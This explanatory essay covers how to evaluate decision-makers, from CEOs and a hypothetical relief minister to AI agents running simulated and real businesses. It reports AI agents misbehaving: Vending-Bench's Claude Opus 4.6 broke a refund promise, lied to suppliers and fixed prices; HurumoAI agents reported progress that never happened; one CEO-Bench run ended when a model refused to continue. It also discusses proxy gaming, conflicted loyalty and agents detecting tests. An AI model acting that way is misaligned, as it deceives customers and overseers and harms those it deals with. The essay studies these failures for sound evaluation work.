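For companies, illness provides a test similar to Jones and Olken's. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) estimated how the results of 12,753 Danish firms changed when the chief executive was in hospital, using data from 1996 to 2012. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. The executives probably missed much more than ten days of work, because employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those with no hospital stay. When other senior managers were in hospital, the effect was about half as large. Effects were large in family firms and in firms without a board.

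Bennedsen and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at illnesses that stress does not cause, which poor company performance is unlikely to have brought on. They also got similar results when they looked only at the deadliest diseases, for which chief executives are unlikely to have delayed treatment until a quiet period.

Studies of chief executives' absences measure what happens when the same person is present or absent, but an appointing body has to choose between different people. Berry and Fowler came closer to that question by testing whether one chief executive gets different results from another. They applied their shuffling test to nearly 600 major American companies and nine measures, including profitability, investment and debt. Only cash holdings showed a statistically significant effect, and if the nine tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least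 one such result by luck alone. This is compatible with absences doing harm, because a firm may suffer when nobody is fully in charge even if most plausible candidates would run it about equally well. The test counts only results from a chief executive's time in the job, so it would miss an investment that pays off under a successor.

Share prices suggest that some chief executives are better than others. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) studied how share prices reacted when chief executives died. The reactions predicted later changes in operating performance, so shareholders seem to have known which chief executives were good. The reactions also suggest that many had been reducing the value of their companies.

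A study by Bris and Zargari, described in Board Agenda's *Do we overestimate impact CEOs on company performance* (2021), attributes only about 2% of the variability in stock returns to chief executives. Stock returns are a severe test of competence because share prices already reflect the performance investors expect, so a chief executive who is exactly as good as they expected will produce ordinary returns.

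Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested whether concentrated authority makes a company's results more variable. They measured a chief executive's power mainly by formal titles, whether he had founded the firm, and whether he was the only insider on its board. Stock returns varied more in firms with powerful chief executives, as Sah's argument would predict. Later researchers have not always found the same difference. Founders may also tend to run young firms in unsettled industries, where returns would vary a lot whoever was in charge.

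### What an appointing body can learn, and when

The appointing body can find out which of the job's decisions are regular enough for skill to develop, and whether the candidate has made many such decisions and learned the results. It can test her on old cases and look at the people she has appointed. It can also examine how she treats her own plans. Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member spends two minutes writing down why. The leader reads out a reason first. A candidate who can't think of any reason her own plan might fail is probably overconfident.

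The body judging a minister can't learn in advance how she will handle a kind of crisis that nobody has faced before. Her record in office will usually be too short for it to tell whether she is better than her rivals, and it can't rerun her five years in office the way it can run an AI agent through the same simulated business many times. But even without knowing how able she is, the body can work out the worst loss she could cause. If the country could not recover from that loss, the body can divide the authority or require joint approval for the few decisions that could cause it.

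After the appointment, the overall results will take years to mean much, but individual decisions can be judged sooner. Each time the minister chooses a road for a convoy, she might write down how likely she thinks it is to stay open. If she gives 50 roads an 80% chance, about 40 of them should stay open. If only 25 do, she is badly overconfident, and the body can know this within a season. The record would also give her the quick, clear feedback that people need to improve, as long as the person who checks whether the roads stayed open does not depend on her for their career.

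## Checking whose goals the decision-maker serves

A well-informed and able minister can still use the grain for something other than feeding the hungry. But an assessor has to decide whose goals she is supposed to serve before calling her own goals wrong. A minister who sends every tonne to her own party's villages serves those villages well but leaves none for hungry people elsewhere.

### Whose goals count

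The relief minister's decisions affect people other than the president who appointed her. Taxpayers pay for the grain, and hungry people depend on it. Farmers lose income if free grain drives down prices, and families across the border may go without if she bans exports. She can serve some of these groups faithfully while harming others, just as a chief executive who dumps waste in a river may be doing what the shareholders want.

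Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, treats a polluter as an agent whose principal is society. He also treats a driver who causes a collision as the agent of the person he hits, though he admits that this is an odd use of language. On this view, people can be principals because a decision affects them, even if they never hired the person who made it. An assessor can list everyone the minister's decisions affect and note who can neither reward nor remove her, since those are the people she is most likely to neglect.

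AI assistants often serve both a user and the company that provides them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that an assistant has a conflict of loyalty if the company optimises it partly to keep users coming back or spending money. The paper applies a rule for fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must put someone else's interests first. Fiduciaries must eliminate a conflict if they can, keep it from influencing their judgement if they can't, and stop the activity if neither is possible. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, but training can mix an assistant's goals of serving the user and serving the company in ways that developers struggle to disentangle.

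### What the principal cannot see

Arrow distinguishes two reasons why a principal can't simply check whether an agent is serving her. With hidden action, she can't see what the agent does. A patient can't tell how diligent a doctor is, even from the result, because recovery depends partly on luck. With hidden information, she may see the action but not what the agent knew when choosing it. Factories in a planned economy, for example, may hide how much they could produce so that the planners give them easier targets.

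Citizens face both problems with the minister. They can't tell whether she studied the harvest reports carefully. They see her lorries going north but don't know whether the reports showed that the south was hungrier.

Paying for results can help with hidden action. A landlord who can't watch a tenant may take a share of the crop instead of paying wages, so that the tenant gains from working harder without bearing the whole risk of bad weather. Hidden information needs a different remedy, such as publishing the reports the minister had when she decided. Principals can also design choices that lead agents to reveal what they know, but Arrow shows that this typically makes decisions less efficient. He adds that doctors fit the theory almost perfectly, yet their fees don't depend on whether patients recover. Much of their incentive to serve patients well comes from professional ethics and reputation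 instead.

### Rewarding what can be measured

Paying for results can make matters worse when only some results are measurable. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with a homeowner who hires a builder. She can measure whether he finishes on time, but not how much attention he pays to detail. For a fixed wage, he is willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he divides it as she asks. If she offers a bonus for speed, every hour he spends on detail reduces his bonus, so he stops attending to it. If a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to her, her best choice is to offer no bonus.

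This result depends on the builder being willing to work without a bonus, and on his attention being equally easy to move from one task to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the agent doesn't mind risk and does some of each task, the best reward for a unit of effort on the measured task is

B1 − cB2,

where B1 and B2 are the values to the principal of slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and c is how much unmeasured effort falls when measured effort rises by one unit. Suppose extra effort on delivering grain is worth 10 and extra effort on finding out who is hungry is worth 20. If each unit of effort on delivery takes 0.3 units away from finding the hungry, the best reward is 4. If it takes away 0.5, the best reward is zero. If the two tasks help each other, for instance because drivers learn who is hungry as they deliver, c is negative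 and the reward should be more than 10.

A minister may therefore neglect remote villages because the government rewards her for other work. An assessor should find out what earns her money or promotion before concluding that she doesn't care about the villages.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else, so that strong rewards for the first person don't draw effort away from the unmeasured work. That is difficult at the top, because much of the minister's job is weighing deliveries against less measurable needs. They also suggest that when an agent's performance is hard to measure, the principal should restrict what else the agent may do. This suits the minister better, and could mean forbidding her to own a grain business.

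### Road building in Kenya

Kenya is an unusually good place to test whose goals a head of state served, because the presidency passed between ethnic groups and two presidents ruled both with and without legal opposition parties. For *The Value of Democracy*, Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues (2015) collected records of road spending in all 41 districts from 1963 to 2011. Thirty-eight of the districts had a majority ethnic group. The president's office closely controlled road projects, and roads accounted for about 15% of the development budget.

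The study divided each district's share of road spending by its share of the population, so a value of 1 means spending in proportion to population. Districts that shared the president's ethnicity received about twice as much as they otherwise would have over the whole period, and almost three times as much under one-party rule. The favouritism was greater for paved roads, where the president's districts got nearly five times the length. The study measured these roads separately, from Michelin maps, in case the government's accounts were wrong.

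Favouritism rose under Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, after Kenya banned its main opposition party in 1969. It fell under Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, after Kenya allowed opposition parties again from the early 1990s. The fall is statistically significant, but in Burgess and colleagues' preferred estimate, the president's districts still received about 40% extra in democratic years. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out either zero or the average for the whole period, so it doesn't establish their claim that favouritism disappeared under democracy.

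Poor planning is an unlikely explanation for the pattern. When Kenyatta died in 1978 and Moi succeeded him, the value for Kalenjin districts rose from about 0.5 to nearly 3, while spending in Kikuyu districts fell. The country's road needs can't have changed that suddenly. Burgess and colleagues also worked out where the same length of paved road would have gone if planners had connected large, nearby towns first, and that network did not favour the president's districts. Spending also did not follow the ethnicity of other cabinet ministers, except to a lesser extent the vice-president's, which suggests that the president mattered most.

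A president's motive is harder to establish than the favouritism. In the study's model, he cares only about what he can take for himself. He taxes everyone heavily and gives his own group just enough roads and other benefits to keep its support. Its members accept this because they fear that a president from the other group would take even more. They do better than everyone else but worse than they would under an honest government. If the model is right, the president was not really serving the Kalenjin or the Kikuyu either.

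This evidence comes from one country with only a few changes of president and regime, and the return of opposition parties followed the end of the Cold War and a suspension of foreign aid. Moi won the elections of 1992 and 1997 with the help of widespread fraud. Favouritism still fell, which suggests that a freer press and a more active parliament can restrain a president even when elections are badly flawed.

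### When competence makes an incomplete goal dangerous

A decision-maker can also do harm by faithfully pursuing a goal that leaves something out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares specifying an AI system's reward to the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom studied, since in both cases an agent pursues a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants.

Suppose the minister has ten units of grain to divide, x for towns and y for villages. The true value of a division is √x + √y, so each extra unit to either does less good than the one before. The government counts only deliveries to towns and rewards her for x alone. At the start, x is 2 and y is 8.

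| Units moved to towns | Towns (x) | Villages (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

As the minister becomes more competent, she first helps the country and then harms it, while her measured results improve throughout. If she can move only three units, the country is better off, but if she can move all eight, it is worse off than if she had done nothing. If the division had been equal at the start, every unit moved would have done harm.

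Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a much more general result. They assume that people care about several things, that more of each is better, and that limited resources force trade-offs between them. An AI agent's reward covers only some of these things, and the agent increases that reward as far as it can. The theorem states that the true value then eventually falls to any level one cares to name, however low, if two conditions hold:

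- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of value, the set of feasible states with at least that value is compact.)
- At least one of the things the reward leaves out can get bad enough.

Diminishing returns usually satisfy the first condition. They are sufficient if the benefit of a little more of each thing, relative to the resources it uses up, keeps falling towards zero, as long as the separate values and resource uses add up and a little more of something never takes almost no resources. The grain example shows the rise and fall but not the unlimited loss, because the villages can't have less than no grain and the value never drops below 3.16. The theorem also assumes an agent that pushes its reward to the limit. A minister who gets tired or has some sympathy for the villages may stop well before that.

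A proxy can go wrong even if it includes the final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can lead an agent to stay at that step. Suppose a ministry earns 100 points each time it ends a food shortage and 5 points for each day its warehouses are full. If refilling them after a shortage takes 200 days, the ministry gives up 1,000 points to earn 100, so it scores far more by never releasing the food.

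Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the agent from changing anything its reward leaves out, which is hard to do when nobody has a complete list of those things. The other is to revise the reward regularly. In the grain example, the government could reward deliveries to towns until the division is equal and then stop rewarding them. Regular revision works in their model only if the agent doesn't waste resources, change things faster than people can respond, or prevent people from revising the reward.

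### AI agents that act on their users' wealth

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal AI agents serve the people who use them. The researchers asked 13 models to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from fixed lists of 200 options. The 32 invented users were all called Alex and made the same requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", but differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The agents could look up the users' profiles or read their email. Each agent recommended five options, and the researchers compared the average price of the options recommended to rich and poor users.

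Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users for every type of product with usable results. The table shows the gap for three models with full access to the user's profile, and the gap in flight prices when the user asked for the cheapest option.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, when asked for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
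| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |

Most of the gap came from agents recommending more expensive insurance to rich users. The insurance they recommended to rich users cost $172 a month more than what an agent given no information about the user recommended, while the insurance they recommended to poor users cost only $14 a month less.

A request for the cheapest flight is a clearer test of whether an agent is acting against a user's interests than an ordinary request. On an ordinary request, a price gap between rich and poor users may arise because rich travellers want better seats. The models differed greatly when asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. It had to name five flights, which explains why neither average was as low as $91, the price of the cheapest, but not why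 rich users got more expensive ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps overall but mostly did as the user asked. The agents rarely mentioned that they had traded price against anything else.

Setting a maximum price in dollars nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Blocking access to financial information also removed most of the gap. Blocking other information usually didn't help, and Claude Opus 4.8's insurance gap grew from $284 to $317 without employment details. Letting an agent read less email could also widen the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap on flights was $175 after it opened two emails and $91 with the whole inbox, probably because it opened the two financial emails first.

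All the users were invented, and each was either rich or poor. The study used American products, covered only single requests, and didn't test an instruction to ignore the user's wealth. It also left out five of the 39 combinations of model and product because the models often made up options or prices.

No seller was paying for these recommendations. When a seller does pay, users may be able to protect themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a user request of about 30 tokens stopped all 12 models tested from favouring sponsored products. The exception, according to the paper, is harmful sponsored products, where users' own precautions are unlikely to be enough.

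### Telling bad goals from incompetence

If a minister is merely incompetent, her mistakes should help her supporters about as often as they hurt them. Suppose an assessor finds ten districts that received the wrong amount of grain, and in eight of them the mistake favoured the minister's party. If each mistake were equally likely to go either way, the chance of eight or more favouring the party would be only 5.5%. But if the assessor also checks for mistakes that favour the minister's relatives, donors, home region and other groups, a pattern becomes more likely to appear by luck. With 20 unrelated groups, the chance that at least one seems favoured to this degree is about two in three. The assessor should therefore decide which groups to check before looking at the mistakes.

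The mistakes may also have a common cause unrelated to loyalty. The minister may know more about her home region's needs because her relatives ring her up. In Kenya, the return of opposition parties helps to rule out this explanation. Moi knew as much about Kalenjin districts after 1992 as before, so favouritism based on knowledge should have continued.

Changing who benefits while keeping everything else the same is more informative. This is hard to do with a minister but easy with an AI system. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a model that had to recommend whether to continue a research programme. Operating income was $30,000 short of the target for the chief executive's bonus, and ending the programme would save $75,000. The model noted this in its reasoning, then recommended ending the programme, citing the lead chemist's departure and pressure on margins. Those might have been good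 reasons. Comparing cases with different beneficiaries helps to show whether a model is responding to the bonus or is just cautious about investment. The paper does not claim that the model recognised a conflict of interest and hid it.

Mistakes that disappear when someone is watching are another sign that a decision-maker is serving other goals. On Indonesian village roads, unexplained spending fell when villages expected an audit, although the villagers had not become better builders. This shows only that people could have done better, since an honest but lazy official also works harder when watched. A nervous official may do worse when watched, and a dishonest one who knows when the inspectors are coming can pass inspections without behaving well the rest of the time.

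All these tests can miss a bias that enters before the decision. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulated shopping platform asks customers mainly about the feature on which a sponsored product does best. The AI system recommending products has no information about the sponsorship and follows the customer's answers faithfully, but it can still choose a worse product. Testing only that system would not reveal the bias. An assessor evaluating a minister should also find out who chose the questions on the district reporting forms.

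Incompetence can also hide bad goals. Two of the smallest models in Priyanshu and colleagues' study recommended flights at nearly the same price to rich and poor users. GPT-5-nano found the financial information and didn't use it. Qwen3.5-2B looked it up in only 30% of trials, so its small price gap may show only that it often lacked the information. An assessor who sees no favouritism from a minister should check whether she knew which districts supported her and was able to send them more grain.

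If the tests are inconclusive, the ministry can require both the minister and an official to approve decisions, where the official has separate information and nothing to gain from the districts she favours. This gives some protection whether or not her errors are honest.

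## Trying out an AI agent before putting it in charge

An AI agent, unlike a minister, can run the same simulated organisation again and again. Researchers have tested many agents this way, mostly by having them run small businesses. The trials are relevant to all three assumptions, about information, competence and goals, because an agent can lose money because it lacks information or uses it badly, and it can make money by cheating people.

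### A software company for 500 days

CEO-Bench, which researchers at Princeton University released in 2026, puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices and buying advertising, and it can write programs to search 19 tables of company records. Its score is the cash left after 500 simulated days. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

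The market has 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for research. It never sees how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer this from cancellations, complaints and support requests. These signs come late. The simulator calculates a customer's satisfaction each day as

S(today) = λS(yesterday) + (1 − λ)x,

where x is how far that day's service exceeds what the customer expects for the price, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly opinions change. If λ were 0.9 and x fell overnight from +10 to −10, satisfaction would stay above zero for six days. Customers also decide whether to renew only every 30 days, so a mistake made just after a billing day may cause no cancellations for four weeks. Meanwhile a competitor keeps raising customers' expectations, partly by copying the agent's improvements.

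The researchers ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. In the current results, only three models finished above $1 million in any run. The table shows these three and some of the others.

| Model | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
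| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | none (all runs bankrupt) | 3 of 3 |

All the runs used the same random seed, the number that sets the simulator's chance events, so no run started in an easier market. GPT-5.6 Sol still made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two. Ranking models by their best run favors erratic ones, because an agent that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, while the owner of a real company gets only one attempt. Qwen 3.7 Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoided bankruptcy, but even in their best runs they lost 63% and 92% of the money, respectively.

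Many of the weaker agents' mistakes were failures of competence, because the information they needed was in the company's records. For example, each group of customers had a best advertising channel, which an agent could find by checking where earlier customers had come from. An agent choosing at random would have put 20% of its advertising money into the best channel. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 put in a larger share than that, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put in a smaller one.

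In the successful runs, the agents pursued the goal they were given, but that goal was a poor proxy for what most owners want. The score counted only cash on day 500, so the agents had no reason to leave a working company behind. Claude Opus 4.8's best run had no customers left by the middle of the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol's had none by day 420.

The software through which a model acts also affects the result. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse in Claude Code and Codex, their developers' programming assistants, than with a minimal set of tools. They acted less often in the programming assistants, possibly because the built-in instructions are meant for software development. An assessor should therefore test the whole system that will do the job, since a good result for the model alone may not carry over.

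### Beating a simple program

A simple program that uses no language model made $15.8 million, more than any of the models did. It sets three fixed prices, concentrates on one group of customers, spends a fixed amount each day on advertising and product development for that group, and adjusts computing capacity to match recent use.

The program had two advantages over the agents. The researchers tried 24 versions of it in the same simulation and reported the best. It also advertised through the channel that the simulator's table listed as most effective, which the agents had to work out for themselves, so some of the gap reflects better information. The program's success still shows that a simple strategy could make far more money than most agents did, and that those agents failed to find one as good.

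The first version of the study had the opposite result. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported that Claude Fable 5 made $47.2 million in its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 made $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 made $21.3 million. All three beat the program, whose score was the same as it is now. Even then, the figures had to be read with care, because one Fable 5 run stopped when the model refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two. An organization that chose an agent based on those results would have found a few weeks later that the agent no longer beat a fixed set of rules. Rerunning the test would be safer than relying on either set of figures.

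*CEO Arena* (2026) reports somewhat better results for agents. Companies run by eight language models compete in the same market for 500 days, and a rule-based chief executive replaces each model in turn. Over 24 results for each competitor, the rule-based executive ranked fourth, behind three of the models, and never went bankrupt. Its average score was negative, however, so beating it may not have required much skill.

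*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by having six agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a simulated coffee trade for 90 days. Each agent tried to maximise its own net income while negotiating with the others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. But ranking agents against one another doesn't show whether the best of them is good enough for an owner to put in charge.

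### Agents that ignore what they know

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents a trial that makes it easier to tell a lack of information from a lack of competence. The agent runs a startup for a simulated year with $200,000, eight employees and six possible clients. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work grows to at least three times the advertised amount, so the company almost always misses the deadline and pays a penalty of 35% of the fee. The agent remembers only its last 20 turns and the notes it writes for itself.

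Of 12 models, five made a profit on average over three runs. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each averaged more than $1 million.

At first, no agent knows which clients are dishonest, so early losses to them are failures of information. But the agent's instructions include a warning that some clients are unreliable, and it can list every client's past successes and failures with a single command. Even so, half the models took jobs from dishonest clients more often than if they had chosen at random. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never named a client to avoid in its notes. By then the agents had access to the information but were not using it, which is a failure of competence.

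Staffing mistakes are a clearer case, because the agent could see how much work each job needed and how fast each employee worked. For seven models, poor staffing still caused a substantial share of missed deadlines.

Some agents worked out the right thing to do and then didn't do it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a job could be finished in time, and a rule to take one job at a time. On the next turn it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them, and it went on to average about seven at once. This may be partly because agents were instructed to run several jobs together when possible. Grok 4.20 recorded that it was running out of money but, with six days' funds left, took a job from a client whose jobs it had never completed successfully.

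Note-taking was the strongest predictor of success, according to He and colleagues, but it didn't guarantee it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 but went bankrupt in two of its three runs, while GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million. A longer memory didn't reliably help either. When the researchers let four models remember more turns, three did best with 30 and one with the original 20, and each did worse beyond its best length. An assessor who reads an agent's plans should therefore also check whether the agent acted on them.

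### Profit from bad conduct

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. In the first version, from 2025, one Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived, a mistake it could have corrected by checking its stock. Unable to stock the machine, it decided to close the business. When the simulator kept charging the $2 daily fee, the agent tried to report the charge to the FBI.

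Later models run the machine much better. In the second version, an agent starts with $500 and trades for a year. Claude Fable 5 finished with about $5,700 on average over five runs. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged about $8,000, and described some of its methods. The agent promised a customer a refund but kept the money. To get lower prices, it falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. In a version with competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices. When one of them asked about suppliers, it recommended expensive ones and didn't reveal its own.

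Claude Opus 4.6 was well informed and competent, and its bank balance alone would have made it look like an excellent candidate, but it served its owner at the expense of almost everyone else it dealt with. It is unclear how far this reveals the model's own goals, because it was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance and Andon Labs noticed signs that it had recognised the simulation. A useful follow-up would be to repeat the trial with an instruction to obey the law and treat customers honestly, and see how much of the bad conduct remains.

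The simulator may also reward dishonesty. The Decoder reports that the Princeton researchers did not use a language model as referee because they saw this weakness in Vending-Bench, where a simulated supplier can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. A real supplier might ask for a deposit or stop answering.

### A real shop and a real company

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs to let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. In this experiment, called Project Vend, the agent found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. Anthropic's account of the first month, when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, includes failures of all three kinds:

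- It sold metal cubes at a loss because it had set prices without finding out what they cost. This was a failure of information, though the agent could have looked the cost up.
- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks available online for $15, and the agent merely said that it would keep the request in mind. It had the facts and missed the profit, which is a failure of competence.
- Staff talked it into discounts and free items. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please, in which case it was putting its customers' wishes ahead of the shop's. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, the agent announced an end to discounts and resumed them within days.

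The agent also invented facts. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and once said it would deliver goods in person wearing a blazer and tie. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase, in which it had moved the agent to newer models and given it customer records, better web search tools, and a stock list showing what each item had cost. It also required the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes became realistic, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thought these procedures were among the most useful changes, and they addressed the same sort of error the agent had made with the cubes.

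Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper in line. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each cost the shop the full price of an item. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of its chief executive. Both agents were versions of Claude, so the chief executive probably had the same weakness it was supposed to correct in the shopkeeper.

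Staff who tested the shop kept finding new problems. The two agents favored a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, until someone told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. In a similar trial in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters used forged board documents to take control away from the chief executive, and the shop ended more than $1,000 in debt. The forgeries gave the agents false information, but competent managers would have checked the documents.

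In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a startup with AI agents as its executives and staff. He found that the agents reported user tests and other progress that had never happened. They had no careers to protect, so false reports can occur without the motives that distorted China's harvest figures. The case is an anecdote rather than a test, and Ratliff's account may overrepresent odd failures because they make better episodes for his podcast about the company.

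### A trial procedure

Suppose the relief ministry is considering an AI agent to buy its grain. The ministry should first write down a simple rule, such as buying from the cheapest supplier that has delivered on time before, and decide how much better the agent must do to be worth using. The rule and the agent should have the same information. If officials adjust the rule using some simulated seasons, they should compare it with the agent on different ones, because a rule fitted to the test seasons can look better than it is.

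The ministry should then run the agent many times and look at all the results, including the worst. Three runs provide very little evidence about rare failures. If an agent goes bankrupt with probability q in each independent run, it survives all n runs with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the highest bankruptcy rate that n safe runs cannot rule out at the usual 95% confidence level.

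| Runs without a bankruptcy | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Claude Fable 5's best run on CEO-Bench cost about $265 in computing, so 59 runs at that price would cost about $16,000. That total is a lot for a test but little compared with a national grain budget.

The ministry should change conditions partway through some runs. A supplier that has been honest for months could stop delivering, or a port could close. When the Princeton researchers removed the competitor from CEO-Bench, the task became much easier, which suggests that a trial in a stable market would overstate an agent's ability. The ministry should also vary when the agent learns of a change. If the agent copes well when told at once but badly when it has to work out the change from late deliveries, better reporting may help more than a better model.

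Officials also need to compare the agent's messages with its actions, for instance by matching promised refunds to payments. In a simulation, they can also check the agent's reports against the true figures, which the simulator records. Sugiura and colleagues designed a test of whether agents inflate their numbers under pressure to meet a target, since such targets are a common cause of accounting fraud in human firms. The ministry could run the same season with and without a delivery target and see whether the agent's reported deliveries differ more from the real ones when it has a target. It should decide beforehand which kinds of misconduct would rule an agent out, so that nobody excuses them because the agent made a high profit.

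Even 59 clean runs are evidence only of how the agent behaves in the simulation. CEO-Bench represents the product by a single measure of quality, because the researchers found no reliable way to assess more creative changes, and it leaves out legal compliance, security and raising money. An agent could do well there without being able to invent a product or stay within the law. Simulated customers also try only the tricks their designers thought of, while the staff at Anthropic and the reporters in the newsroom kept coming up with new ones. An agent that recognises a simulation may also behave differently when the grain is real, and more simulated runs won't reveal that.

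The last step is therefore a small trial with real suppliers, in which the ministry limits the damage a failure can do. Suppose the agent buys for one district from an account that lets it spend $2,000 a day, and an official checks deliveries every seven days. It can spend at most $14,000 between checks. But an agent can also do harm without spending anything, by making promises, as nearly happened with the onion contract. The ministry should therefore tell suppliers in advance that larger or longer contracts need an official's signature. Because the spending limit protects only the ministry's money, it should also hold enough grain in reserve to feed the district if every purchase fails.

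## Deciding how much authority to hand over

An AI agent that buys grain within a daily spending limit has part of the minister's authority. She could instead give it full control of the purchases, or ask for its advice and decide herself. Economists have compared these choices, mostly with human agents in mind, in a model where the agent knows more than the principal and wants something slightly different.

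### Four ways to use a better-informed agent

Suppose a district needs between 0 and 1,000 tonnes of grain, and as far as the minister knows, every amount in that range is equally likely. The district officer knows the right amount, but he always wants 100 tonnes more because he puts his own district first. In thousands of tonnes, the right amount ω is between 0 and 1, and the officer's bias b is 0.1. The minister's loss is the squared distance between the amount sent and ω, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. She knows b, and she can't pay the officer to behave differently.

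If she decides without asking him, her best choice is 0.5. Her average loss is then the variance of ω, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If she asks him and then decides, he has a reason to exaggerate. She can't simply subtract 100 tonnes from his figure, because he would expect that and add another 100. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in this situation the adviser in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. Suppose there are two intervals that meet at x. The minister sends the midpoint of whichever one he names, either x/2 or (1 + x)/2. He will name the right one only if, when the truth is exactly x, he is indifferent between these two amounts. The amount he wants, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

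x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 0.5 − 2b.

With b at 0.1, x is 0.3. The officer can credibly tell her only whether the district needs more or less than 300 tonnes. She sends 650 tonnes if he says more and 150 if he says less. An interval of length ℓ adds ℓ³/12 to her average loss, because the need falls in it with probability ℓ and the variance within it is ℓ²/12. Her total average loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. He could credibly distinguish three intervals only if b were below 1/12. Once b reaches 0.25, he can't credibly distinguish even two, so asking him is no better than guessing.

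If she hands the decision over, he sends ω + b every time. Her loss is b², or 0.010.

She can also hand it over with a ceiling. Bengt Holmstrom analysed this arrangement in 1984, and Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, set out his solution for the present case, which is a ceiling of 1 − b. The officer may then send anything up to 900 tonnes. As long as ω is below 1 − 2b, he sends the amount he wants and the minister loses b². Above that point he sends 1 − b, which may be anything from b too much to b too little, and the squared error averages b²/3. Her loss is

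(1 − 2b)b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3,

or about 0.0087. The ceiling affects him only when the district needs between 800 and 1,000 tonnes, and 900 is what the minister would send if that were all she knew.

The table adds an officer who wants 300 tonnes too much.

| Choice | Average loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide without asking | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Ask, then decide | b² + 1/48 with two intervals, 1/12 if b is 0.25 or more | 0.031 | 0.083 |
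| Hand over | b² | 0.010 | 0.090 |
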